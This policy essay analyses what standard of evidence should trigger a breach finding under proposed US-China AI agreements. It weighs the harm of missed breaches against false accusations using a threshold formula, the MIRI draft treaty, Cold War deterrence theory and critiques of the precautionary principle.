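# The catastrophic costs of wrongly finding that an AI agreement was breached

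## What a breach finding is and how it can be wrong

A breach finding is a declaration that a party to an international agreement on artificial intelligence has broken one of the agreement's limits. The United States and China have never made one against each other, because no binding limit on AI exists between them. People who propose such limits still argue about findings, because an agreement restrains its parties only if they can tell when one of them is cheating. With AI, the evidence will often be thin, such as a building in a satellite photograph, an estimate of electricity use, or a defector's story. If a government waits for proof, it may learn too late that its rival has finished a system too dangerous to leave running. Acting on a hint, however, may mean punishing a country that kept its word, which in the worst case could start a conflict or destroy the agreement. How much evidence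 should be enough depends on how much damage each mistake would do.

A breach finding is a declaration that a particular party has crossed a red line, made either by a body the parties have appointed or by a state acting alone. A red line is a limit on AI development or use that the parties have agreed not to cross. It might forbid a use, such as letting software decide to launch nuclear weapons, or cap the computing power that anyone may use to build a single system. Verification means checking compliance through inspections, records and technical monitoring. Verification or ordinary spying will sometimes produce an alarm, which is a signal that suggests a breach and that nobody has yet judged. An alarm is a reason to investigate further, and it may not lead to a breach finding. A breach finding gives the other parties a public reason to retaliate or leave the agreement, which an alarm alone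 does not.

The accused party either committed the breach or did not, and the judges either declare a breach or do not, so four results are possible.

| | The party crossed the red line | The party did not cross it |
|---|---|---|
| **Breach declared** | Correct finding | False finding |
| **No breach declared** | Missed breach | Correct restraint |

A false finding is a breach finding against a party that did not commit the breach, including when someone else did. A missed breach is one that nobody finds, or that the other parties find too late to act on.

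### The case of country B

Suppose that countries A and B, along with others, have agreed to limit the size of AI training runs. In a training run, a developer builds an AI model by passing enormous quantities of data through it on thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months, and adjusting it along the way. The agreement caps the number of arithmetic operations in any one run and requires each party to declare its large runs in advance.

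Analysts in country A then notice, in satellite images, a data center that country B never declared. It has its own electrical substation and a lot of cooling equipment. They estimate that its power use is high and barely changes between day and night, which is roughly what they would expect from a long training run. They calculate that if it is a training run, it has passed the ceiling. Country B denies everything, and country A must decide whether to declare a breach.

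Every observation in that alarm could be accurate and the finding still false. The chips may be busy with something else, such as running finished models for customers or simulating the weather. There may be a training run that is smaller than A's analysts believe, because they have to estimate the number of operations from the site's electricity use, and that estimate depends on the type of chip and how efficiently the engineers use it. Or B's engineers may have read the agreement differently. If the red line is badly drafted, the parties may disagree about whether a model trained in several stages crosses it, because the ceiling could apply to each stage or to the total.

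Country A could also blame the wrong party. Customers rent computing power across borders, so a chip's location does not show who is using it. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent time, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The run in Country B might belong to a foreign customer, or to a local company that hid it from B's government. The agreement would have to specify whether B is responsible for that company.

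Missed breaches have equally ordinary causes. B could split the training run among several smaller sites, none of which would stand out in satellite images. Or A's analysts could spot the big site, accept the explanation that it runs weather simulations, and learn the truth only after B has finished the model. That would still count as a missed breach, because A would have found out too late to stop it.

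### The threshold

Country A's analysts can give their government a probability that a breach occurred, but not certainty. The government therefore needs a threshold, which is the probability at which it considers the evidence strong enough to declare a breach. The basic rule for setting the threshold is that the government should declare a breach when it expects doing so to prevent more harm than it causes.

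To turn this into a formula, let *p* be the probability that country B really did cross the red line, given everything A knows. Let *F* be the harm done by a false finding. Let *B* be the net harm averted by acting on a real breach (*B* as in benefit; the letter has no connection with the country's name). If A declares a breach, there is a probability *p* that the finding is correct and averts *B*, and a probability 1 − *p* that it is false and causes *F*. Declaring is the better choice when

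*pB* > (1 − *p*)*F*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *B*).

The fraction on the right is the threshold.

*B* is a net benefit because acting on a real breach does some harm and does not always work. The guilty country may retaliate, or move its chips elsewhere and carry on. *B* can therefore be much smaller than the total damage a missed breach would do. *p* is A's judgment about this particular site after weighing everything, including B's denial, and not the accuracy rating of a satellite or sensor.

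When *F* is tiny compared with *B*, the fraction's numerator is tiny compared with its denominator, so the threshold is close to zero. Country A should then declare a breach on almost any alarm, because almost any alarm raises the probability of a breach above the threshold.

In this report, "one-sided precaution" means setting the threshold this way, by the harm from a missed breach, while treating a false finding as nearly harmless. The algebra is sound, but critics dispute the size of *F*. They reply that a false finding could lead to sabotage or strikes on data centers, most directly if states adopt Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which they threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It could also end the agreement and start an unconstrained race, a competition to build more capable AI with no agreed limits and strong pressure to cut safety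 work. If either is likely, *F* belongs on the same scale as *B* and the threshold is well above zero. The formula also allows A only two options, declaring a breach or not declaring one, and governments usually have others.

### Where things stand in late 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who lead competing AI companies, said within days of one another that AI development needs to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) recounts that they did so after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. Amodei published an essay with a plan, part of which would give outside evaluators continuing access to AI laboratories, with badges, desks and company laptops. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Evaluators inside the building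 would have far better evidence than country A has in the hypothetical case, but the arrangement covers only companies that volunteer for it.

Amodei also ranked the agreements that the United States might reach with rival governments. The most feasible, in his view, is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared duty to test models before release would be harder to get. A "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still, and he compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The comparison works better for the agreement itself than for checking compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but how fast a laboratory's models are improving their successors depends on work inside the laboratory's computers. A government that suspected cheating from outside would probably be reasoning from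 chips and electricity, as country A is.

President Donald Trump resisted. On 24 September, as he received Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington, he said he wanted to leave the subject exactly where it was and that China felt the same, in remarks that Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) took from Bloomberg. The two governments did announce something that week. They set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a communication channel for incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general; it does not refer only to systems beyond human ability.)

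Neither arrangement restricts anything. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, observes that both lack any mechanism for verification or enforcement and so fall short of arms control. She prefers to call them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to become more transparent to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation, in which each side answers the other's move with a more damaging one. A working channel would still help country A, which could ask about the data center before accusing anybody. It is unclear whether the channel would cover such a question, because the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and a suspected breach is not obviously one.

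The United States and China have not settled on a name for the technology they agreed to discuss. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it super intelligence. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the American text alongside the Chinese State Council's version, which refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The next exchange is "in November" in the Chinese text and "by November" in the American one. These differences are harmless in a promise to talk, but in a red line, a similar difference between two official texts could determine whether a breach had occurred.

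Washington and Beijing also disagree about where AI rules should come from. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned that the U.S.-China dialogue must not drift toward global governance, Stan reports. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, though it is also willing to keep talking to Washington. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that by 2 October Trump was turning down appeals for cooperation and instead announcing a voluntary accord among the leaders of six American technology companies.

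On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow development, according to the same outlet's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced the new chip restrictions. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.

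Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, AsiaOne reports. This extends the two countries' 2024 affirmation, which Lonergan recalls, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise is the closest thing to a red line that the two governments have agreed on. It would be hard to police, because satellite images could not show whether an officer or a program had approved a strike. Bessent mentioned no means of checking. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

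Country B's data center would not break any limit that Washington and Beijing have agreed to. The debate about breach findings concerns proposed agreements, whose red lines, inspectors and penalties are still undecided. Negotiators would at least choose the threshold before any of them knew who would be accused.

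## The case for declaring a breach on weak evidence

The case for a low threshold starts with people who expect a missed breach to end in disaster for everyone. Several of them work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers argue that an artificial superintelligence built with present methods would probably wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building one. None of the writers discussed here asks for a near-zero threshold or expresses a standard of evidence as a probability. But many of their reasons for strict limits and firm enforcement are also reasons to act before the evidence is good.

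### A loss that nobody can undo

Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and they think governments should not accept even that risk. A country that lost control of such a system would have no chance to correct the mistake.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, propose forbidding anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. As a last resort, they would have governments bomb an unregistered data center, even at the risk of nuclear war, because they believe data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons. Acting late might achieve nothing. A supplement on the book's website, *What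 Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, points out that running an AI takes much less hardware than training it, so copies could be running elsewhere by then. By contrast, a government that wrongly accuses another can apologize, lift its sanctions and pay for the damage.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends this kind of caution in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), which proposes two principles for regulators. When a harm is irreversible and they do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay something now to keep the option of preventing it later, once they know more. When the worst outcome would be a catastrophe, they should take special precautions against it. Sunstein was writing about regulation, but the same reasoning applies to country A and the undeclared data center in country B. By acting on a weak alarm, A would accept a loss now to keep the ability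 to stop a dangerous project.

The case for declaring a breach on weak evidence also depends on how likely the breach is to lead to catastrophe, because the proposed red lines are well short of superintelligence. The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times that many. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low to leave a margin for better algorithms and for mistakes about where the danger begins. A single run just over the limit, using 2025 methods, would probably produce a model much like those already in use. The harm of a false finding should therefore be weighed against the harm of extinction multiplied by the chance that this particular breach causes it, which could be small for one run and large for a sustained secret program.

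A low red line is also different from a low threshold of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares's limit of eight chips determines what counts as a violation, but not how sure a government must be that somebody has more than eight.

### Investigations slower than the breach

Under the MIRI draft, a state that suspects another party of a breach notifies it, and the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to the suspected site. The Council's first members would be the United States and China. Once the Council approves the request, the accused must open the site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues borrowed much of this from the Chemical Weapons Convention but halved its ten-day limit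 for explanations because software developments spread so fast.

A training run could finish before the accused had to acknowledge the complaint. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick for AI computing power, would need about two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 chips would reach it in about 28 hours.

The training runs that would worry MIRI most are much bigger and slower. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would need nearly four months for a run a thousand times the ceiling, which leaves time for several inspections. The argument from speed is more convincing for AI that can do AI research. Scher and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which such systems produce substantially superhuman ones within months or a few years. Much of that work would involve running finished models, and they concede that inspectors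 would find forbidden research of this kind far harder to recognise than a new training run. Country A might then have no obvious event to investigate until the results appeared.

### Evidence in the suspect's hands

Country B knows what its chips are doing, but country A has to infer it. B can turn inspectors away, answer only half of their questions, or offer innocent explanations such as weather simulation. If A requires proof before it declares a breach, the parties best at obstructing inspections are the least likely to be found in breach. Someone arguing for a low threshold would say that when a party creates doubt about its compliance, that doubt should count against it.

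How much a cheater can control the evidence depends on the size of the project. Even a data center inside a mountain needs power. According to the supplement on the book's website, the diesel generators at Cheyenne Mountain, the American military complex in Colorado, could probably run about 10,000 advanced chips. A long training run there would use about one tanker truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would need twenty. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Learning what the chips are doing is a separate problem, and Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty, that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

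The Council's voting rule makes obstruction even easier. The Council acts by consensus, and Article III of the draft makes no exception for an accused member. If the United States or China suspected the other, the suspect could veto the inspection.

The draft deals with obstruction mostly by changing what the accuser has to prove. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility, so an undeclared one is a violation whatever it is computing. Deliberate concealment from satellites and other national intelligence-gathering is also a violation. If inspectors cannot confirm what the chips in a declared facility are doing, the operator must switch them off. Under Article II, the parties assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Under such a treaty, country A would need to show only that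 the chips were in B's data center, whether they were training a model or predicting storms.

These rules let A keep a high threshold and still act, because they replace a complicated fact that A could never be sure of with a simple one that it can be very sure of. But they move some of the risk of error onto the accused. If a company broke the ceiling to build a medical model without getting the exemption the draft allows for such work, it would be presumed to be working on superintelligence.

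### Small violations and reluctant governments

If A insists on near-certainty and B knows it, B can cheat in small steps, each of which leaves A thinking that a violation is likely but not proven. Research is well suited to this because it can involve a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. If B secretly kept up that pace for three years, no single month's work would look like a catastrophe, but B could then stay within the legal ceiling and train a model that would once have taken 27 times as many operations.

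Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, studied a version of this problem during the Cold War. His *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) argued that the risk of detection does not deter a cheater who expects to gain more from the violation than he loses when it comes to light. What he stands to lose depends on world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, and whether that country restores the military position it would have had without the treaty or goes further. Iklé's *After Detection* (1961) warned that governments may find reasons not to respond to violations they have detected, because leaders who negotiated a treaty would have to admit that it failed, and rearming costs money. Forty years later, Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (2001) still called "after detection—what?" the fundamental question about compliance with arms control.

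Sunstein similarly warns in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) that political actors may put off precautions without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. A demanding standard of evidence would give them a respectable excuse. Arguments about evidence can also go on almost indefinitely. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator who had advised on the American–Soviet arms talks known as SALT, complained that the debate over Soviet violations was full of quibbling over technical and legal trivia. He thought the debate distracted from the condition of American forces after two decades of arms control.

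A lower threshold would not overcome the reluctance that worried Iklé, however. A government that looks for excuses not to act on strong evidence will find them more easily if the evidence is weak. His analysis supports preparing a response in advance and convincing potential cheaters that it will be carried out, which is compatible with almost any threshold.

A can also address the problem of accumulation without changing the threshold, by judging the alarms together. If A receives five independent alarms and puts the chance of a real violation behind each at 60%, the chance that all five are false is only about 1%. A could then be nearly certain that B had cheated at least once, even if it couldn't say when. The calculation fails if the alarms share a flaw, such as the same wrong guess about the efficiency of B's chips, because five such alarms provide little more evidence than one.

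### What the MIRI draft permits

Under Article XII of the draft, a state may take "Protective Actions" when there is "credible evidence" that another state or group is carrying out, or imminently intends, activities aimed at superintelligence that violate the agreement. These actions may include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military strikes to disable or destroy AI hardware. They may target countries that never joined or have withdrawn. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

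They do not define "credible evidence". The phrase could mean intelligence from a reliable source, or evidence that makes a violation more likely than not. The same words appear in an earlier version of *Article XII* on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats them without specifying a probability. These texts do not commit MIRI to acting on almost any alarm.

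A state may take Protective Actions only as a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Its actions must be necessary and proportionate. It must limit harm to civilians as far as its mission allows, explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop when the threat has gone. It may not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. Afterwards the Executive Council reviews the action. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can order extra monitoring of the state that acted, make that state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

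These limits mostly govern how a state uses force and do less to stop it from using force on a mistaken belief. The exception for time-sensitive situations could cover most cases in a field where the authors themselves stress speed. The only formal check on the evidence for a strike comes afterward, and because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could veto a ruling against itself. The draft also makes an inspection harder to arrange than an attack, since a state needs the Council's unanimous approval to send inspectors but may launch a Protective Action on its own judgment.

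The legal basis is also uncertain. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. In *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament*, Koplow (2016) considered whether a disarmament treaty could authorise force against violators and noted that Article 103 of the Charter gives it priority over any other treaty, so states could not simply agree to set aside its limits on force. MIRI offers the text as a starting point, and its promoters admit in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that they are not policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes.

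### The assumption about cost

Article XII also bears on the threshold because the parties agree not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocation or retaliate for them. If every government kept that promise, a mistaken strike would destroy a building and its chips and perhaps kill some of the people inside, but it would not start a wider conflict. A false finding would then do far less harm than the end of humanity. But it is unclear whether the promise covers mistakes, because a strike on an innocent country might rest on credible evidence and still be unnecessary.

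The argument for acting on almost any alarm depends on a false finding doing very little harm. By the threshold formula, if a false finding does a thousandth of the harm that acting on a real breach would avert, a probability of about 0.1% is enough, but if the two harms are equal, the probability has to exceed 50%. Irreversibility, speed, obstruction and accumulation all concern the danger of missing a breach, and none of them shows that a false finding is harmless. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) identifies the same gap in precautionary reasoning generally. He accepts the modest claim that regulators may act without decisive evidence of harm, but doubts that stronger versions of the precautionary principle give any guidance, because precautions carry risks of their own.

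The point about obstruction holds up best without the assumption. Country A can treat B's refusal to open its data center as evidence of guilt, however harmful a false finding would be, but this evidence only raises the probability that B breached the agreement. It doesn't change how high that probability must be to declare a breach. The point about small violations also holds, as a reason to weigh alarms together and to have small penalties for small breaches, as long as those penalties don't scare honest parties into leaving the agreement. The need for speed is still a good reason to decide early, but a poor reason to decide against the accused, because having only a day to decide doesn't raise a 10% chance that B is cheating.

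The argument from irreversibility depends most on the assumption that the harm from a false finding is small or reversible. Even without that assumption, the prospect of extinction is a strong reason not to wait for near-certainty. If missing a breach and wrongly finding one are equally bad, country A should act once a breach is slightly more likely than not. But the prospect of extinction justifies a near-zero threshold only under that assumption, and an apology will not undo a war or restore an agreement that has collapsed.

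## The case that a wrong finding can be as costly as a missed breach

The argument against one-sided precaution has three premises:

1. A breach finding can lead states to use force or leave the agreement, even if the accused party kept its word.
2. Force or withdrawal can lead to a catastrophe of the same order as the one that people fear from a missed breach.
3. A government that takes precautions against catastrophe on weak evidence must also take them against a catastrophe that its own false finding might cause.

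If these premises are all true, country A's threshold must be well above zero. The premises about force, withdrawal and catastrophe are predictions about what governments would do and could be wrong. The premise about precaution is harder to reject because it only requires A to be consistent.

No author discussed here makes the whole argument about AI agreements. Its parts come from Cold War theories of how rivals frighten each other into war and from legal criticism of precautionary rules. The closest precedent is Stern and Wiener's *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), which examined the US strategy, adopted in 2002, of attacking potential enemies before a threat was imminent, even on uncertain evidence. Stern and Wiener point out that reducing the chance of missing a real threat generally raises the chance of fighting a needless war. They count the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a probable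 example, because the Americans found no weapons of mass destruction there. A false finding between the United States and China could be worse, because either could retaliate with far more force than Iraq could.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong version of the argument is that a false finding does about as much harm as acting on a real breach would prevent, which puts the threshold for acting near a 50% probability of a breach. The weaker version is only that a false finding does too much harm to ignore.

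The premises alone do not establish the strong claim, because they compare how bad the two catastrophes would be but not how likely each one is. If a missed breach led to disaster ten times as often as a false finding, its expected harm would be far greater, even if the disasters were equally bad.

The weak claim is enough to rule out a near-zero threshold. Dick Cheney, the American vice-president at the time of the Iraq war, favoured such a threshold. Under his "One Per Cent Doctrine", as London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios* explains, officials were to respond to the smallest significant probability of certain threats as if it were a certainty. By the threshold formula, 1% is the right threshold only if a false finding does about a hundredth of the harm that acting on a real breach would prevent.

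An example with invented numbers shows how demanding that condition is. Suppose that a breach like country B's would end in catastrophe one time in five, and that declaring it would prevent half of those catastrophes. Declaring a real breach would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that any declaration, right or wrong, has a 2% chance of setting off an equally large catastrophe. A false finding then adds 2 points of risk (*F*), and a correct one removes a net 10 − 2 = 8 points (*B*). The threshold for declaring a breach is 2 / (2 + 8), or 20%. That is twenty times the 1% probability that would satisfy Cheney, even though 98% of false findings would not set off a catastrophe.

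### How an innocent country reads a breach finding

Suppose A declares a breach, but B's undeclared data center really was simulating the weather. B's government knows the charge is false, so it has to work out why A made it. A may have made an honest mistake or wanted an excuse to cripple B's computing industry. B cannot easily tell which, because A will probably keep its best intelligence secret and would gain from the damage either way.

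B has a particular reason to suspect bad faith. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis describes how governments that know their own intentions are peaceful assume that their rivals know it too. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the US Senate that only a country planning aggression had any reason to fear the NATO treaty. On that view, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence that the Soviets were planning aggression. B could make the same mistake by assuming that A knows B complied, and conclude that the accusation is a pretext. Jervis's *War and Misperception* adds that states are, on average, more likely to overestimate one another's hostility than to underestimate it.

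Next, B considers how to clear its name. It could open the data center, which might satisfy A if A suspected only that building. But B cannot prove that it has no secret training run anywhere. Stern and Wiener describe the same problem in Iraq. Handing over some weapons would have raised suspicions that Saddam Hussein was hiding more, and insisting that he had none would have looked like stonewalling. When inspectors returned in 2002 and found nothing, American intelligence agencies were not persuaded. B may decide that cooperation would not save it either, and that inspectors' reports would give A a better list of targets.

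So B prepares for an attack. It moves chips to scattered or underground sites, puts air defences around the ones it can't move, and turns inspectors away. It may also restart training runs it gave up under the agreement, to avoid falling behind a rival it now expects to cheat. A guilty government would do much the same, so A's analysts would probably take B's preparations as confirmation. Some of these preparations would themselves be violations. MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, forbids deliberate concealment from satellites. A false finding could therefore lead B to breach the agreement, and A might never learn that its original charge was wrong.

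This sequence arises from what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. In a 1976 book he built it into a "spiral model" of how wars begin, in which threats meant to make a rival back down frighten it into arming. He contrasted this with a "deterrence model", in which concessions encourage an aggressor. According to a course note from MIT OpenCourseWare, governments in both models choose policies they wrongly expect to make the other side comply, and the right approach to one kind of rival often makes things worse with the other kind.

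Country A has to choose without knowing which kind of rival it faces. Jervis gives the standard warning against too much sympathy. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and their policy helped bring about a war that devastated Europe. The spiral model gives Country A reason to expect a dangerous reaction if the accused country is innocent, but not to assume that it is innocent.

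His analysis also gives some support to acting early. He argues that the more the two sides would lose if cooperation broke down, the more reason each has to wait for "fairly unambiguous evidence" before turning to force. But a state that is easier to destroy has more reason to act at the first ambiguous sign. Advocates of a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb took the second view, warning that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Russians got it first, while opponents thought America had a large enough margin of safety to wait. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, every country is easy to destroy and also has a great deal to lose if the agreement fails.

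### The burglar and the seagull

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked whether this kind of fear can reinforce itself. He imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

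Schelling found that small fears don't multiply into large ones, so long as both sides are rational and know the basic risks. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being the victim of a surprise attack −0.5. Each side also has some known chance of attacking by mistake or out of irrationality. Both sides hold back if that chance is 20% for each, and both attack if it is 80%. The threshold is 50%, and below it, thinking about the other side's fears gives neither side an extra reason to attack.

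A footnote in the chapter gives the general rule that a side should hold back while the odds that the other will attack are lower than the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly failing to attack. This is the threshold formula written as odds. In Schelling's example the two losses are equal, so the limit is a 50% probability of attack.

The spiral appears once the two sides depend on imperfect warning systems. A radar operator may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and for a given amount of money, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. A government that feels more threatened will demand less evidence before it retaliates, so it becomes more likely to attack in response to a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and tends to lower its own standard. Both can end up in more danger than if they had agreed to use less sensitive systems.

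In an AI agreement, A's threshold could therefore affect B before there is any alarm. If B believes that A will bomb data centers on weak evidence, B has a reason to act on weak evidence that bombers are coming. A might promise to wait for better proof, but Schelling notes that such promises are hard to check because they depend on how long a government will wait to be sure. He suggested that both sides pay for better warning systems, with the richer side perhaps paying for the poorer side's as well. The closest equivalent in AI is better verification, which can reduce both false findings and missed breaches.

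The comparison with surprise attack has limits, because a country can usually wait a week to answer an accusation without losing its ability to answer. The danger is greatest if a finding can lead to a strike within hours, and much smaller if it leads first to a hearing or sanctions. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly may also learn whom they can trust. Acemoglu (2023) models a repeated security dilemma in which states observe each other imperfectly, and finds that gradual learning is possible, as are spirals and cycles of conflict.

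### Precaution against both mistakes

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) gives the reason for applying precaution to wrong findings as well as missed breaches. He calls the strongest versions of the precautionary principle incoherent because they forbid a government any step that might cause serious harm, which can rule out both acting and not acting. One of his examples is George W. Bush's case for invading Iraq, which rested on the danger of waiting until a threat had fully appeared. The invasion was dangerous too, so the same principle could forbid it.

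The precautionary principle would require Country A both to declare a breach, because Country B might be building something catastrophic, and not to declare one, because the declaration might start a war. A would have to overlook the risk of war to think the principle favors a declaration. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls this kind of mistake "system neglect", a failure to consider the wider effects of a precaution.

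This criticism only requires A to compare the two dangers, not to treat them as equal, and the comparison could still favour a fairly low threshold. Stern and Wiener accept that a small probability could justify costly action, since by their calculation a 1% annual chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year. They criticise the American government over Iraq because it probably never carefully weighed the benefit of preventing such an attack against the new risks of invading.

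The economist John Quiggin thinks the comparison should favor restraint when the precaution is a war. Writing as John Q (2004), in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, he grants that governments are ignorant about the results of both attacking and holding back, but argues that the two choices are not really symmetrical, partly because people tend to overestimate their own capabilities. For example, if A overestimates how cleanly it can disable a data center, it will set its threshold too low.

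### Extinction and war

A defender of the low threshold could accept all of this and reply that extinction outweighs war, because humanity might recover from even a terrible war but not from extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares accept a risk of nuclear war for this reason. Sunstein (2005) seems to support this argument in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*, a later chapter of *Laws of Fear*. He suggests that when nobody can put probabilities on catastrophic risks, regulators should identify the worst case under each option and choose the option that eliminates the worst of these. If extinction can follow only from a missed breach, then under this rule A should declare a breach.

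But a false finding could also lead to extinction. If it destroys the agreement and restarts an unconstrained race, it brings back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. Analysts warned in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) that the American–Chinese race already risks driving all of humanity "off a cliff". When declaring a breach and not declaring one can both end in the worst case, a rule about avoiding the worst case gives no reason to prefer either. Sunstein himself warned in 2006 that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

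A more pessimistic view of AI does not necessarily lower the threshold either. Suppose A doubles its estimate of the chance that uncontrolled AI kills everyone. If all the harm in both cases comes from AI, the expected harm of a missed breach and the expected harm of losing the agreement both double, so the threshold stays the same.

The reply is still partly right. A false finding might damage the agreement without ending it, or the parties might negotiate another before anyone built a superintelligence. War and a renewed race also affect the risk of extinction differently, because a war that destroyed data centers, though horrifying, could delay superintelligence. Someone who cared only about extinction could therefore choose a lower threshold than someone who also counted the war dead, but a near-zero threshold would make sense only if a false finding were very unlikely to restart the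 race.

### Countries that are dangerous to accuse

A guilty country can use this argument too, by warning that an accusation would mean war and insisting that its accuser be very sure before making one. Such reasoning might excuse every violator.

The harm a wrong finding can do would not excuse a violator when the evidence is strong. Even if a wrong finding does as much harm as a missed breach, A should declare a breach once its probability passes about 50%, well short of what a criminal court requires. Punishing on weak evidence can also weaken deterrence, because it catches honest countries too. Suppose that A finds 90% of cheats and 10% of honest countries in breach. Obeying then cuts a country's risk of punishment by 80 percentage points. If A lowers its threshold until it catches 99% of cheats and 60% of honest countries, obeying cuts the risk by only 39 points, and cheating becomes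 more tempting. In Schelling's model of a watchdog that may bite innocent passers-by as well as trespassers, the best threat is the smallest one that still deters.

The worry is justified when a country can threaten to retaliate or quit the agreement if it is found in breach. The threat increases the harm a finding would do, so the accuser should require stronger evidence. Jervis notes that when both sides would suffer badly from a breakdown, the one that can credibly threaten to cause it can exploit the other. Charles de Gaulle used such threats to get his way in the Common Market. A weak country would not have this protection, so it could be found in breach on evidence that would be considered insufficient against a nuclear power.

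In the extreme case, no evidence would be enough to justify declaring a breach. In the numerical example, a declaration had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and declaring a real breach removed a 10% chance of one. If the accused could raise that 2% above 10%, A would do more harm than good by declaring a breach, even if A were certain that one had occurred. The violator would then escape unless A could find a less dangerous response.

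## The case for answering doubtful evidence with steps that can be undone

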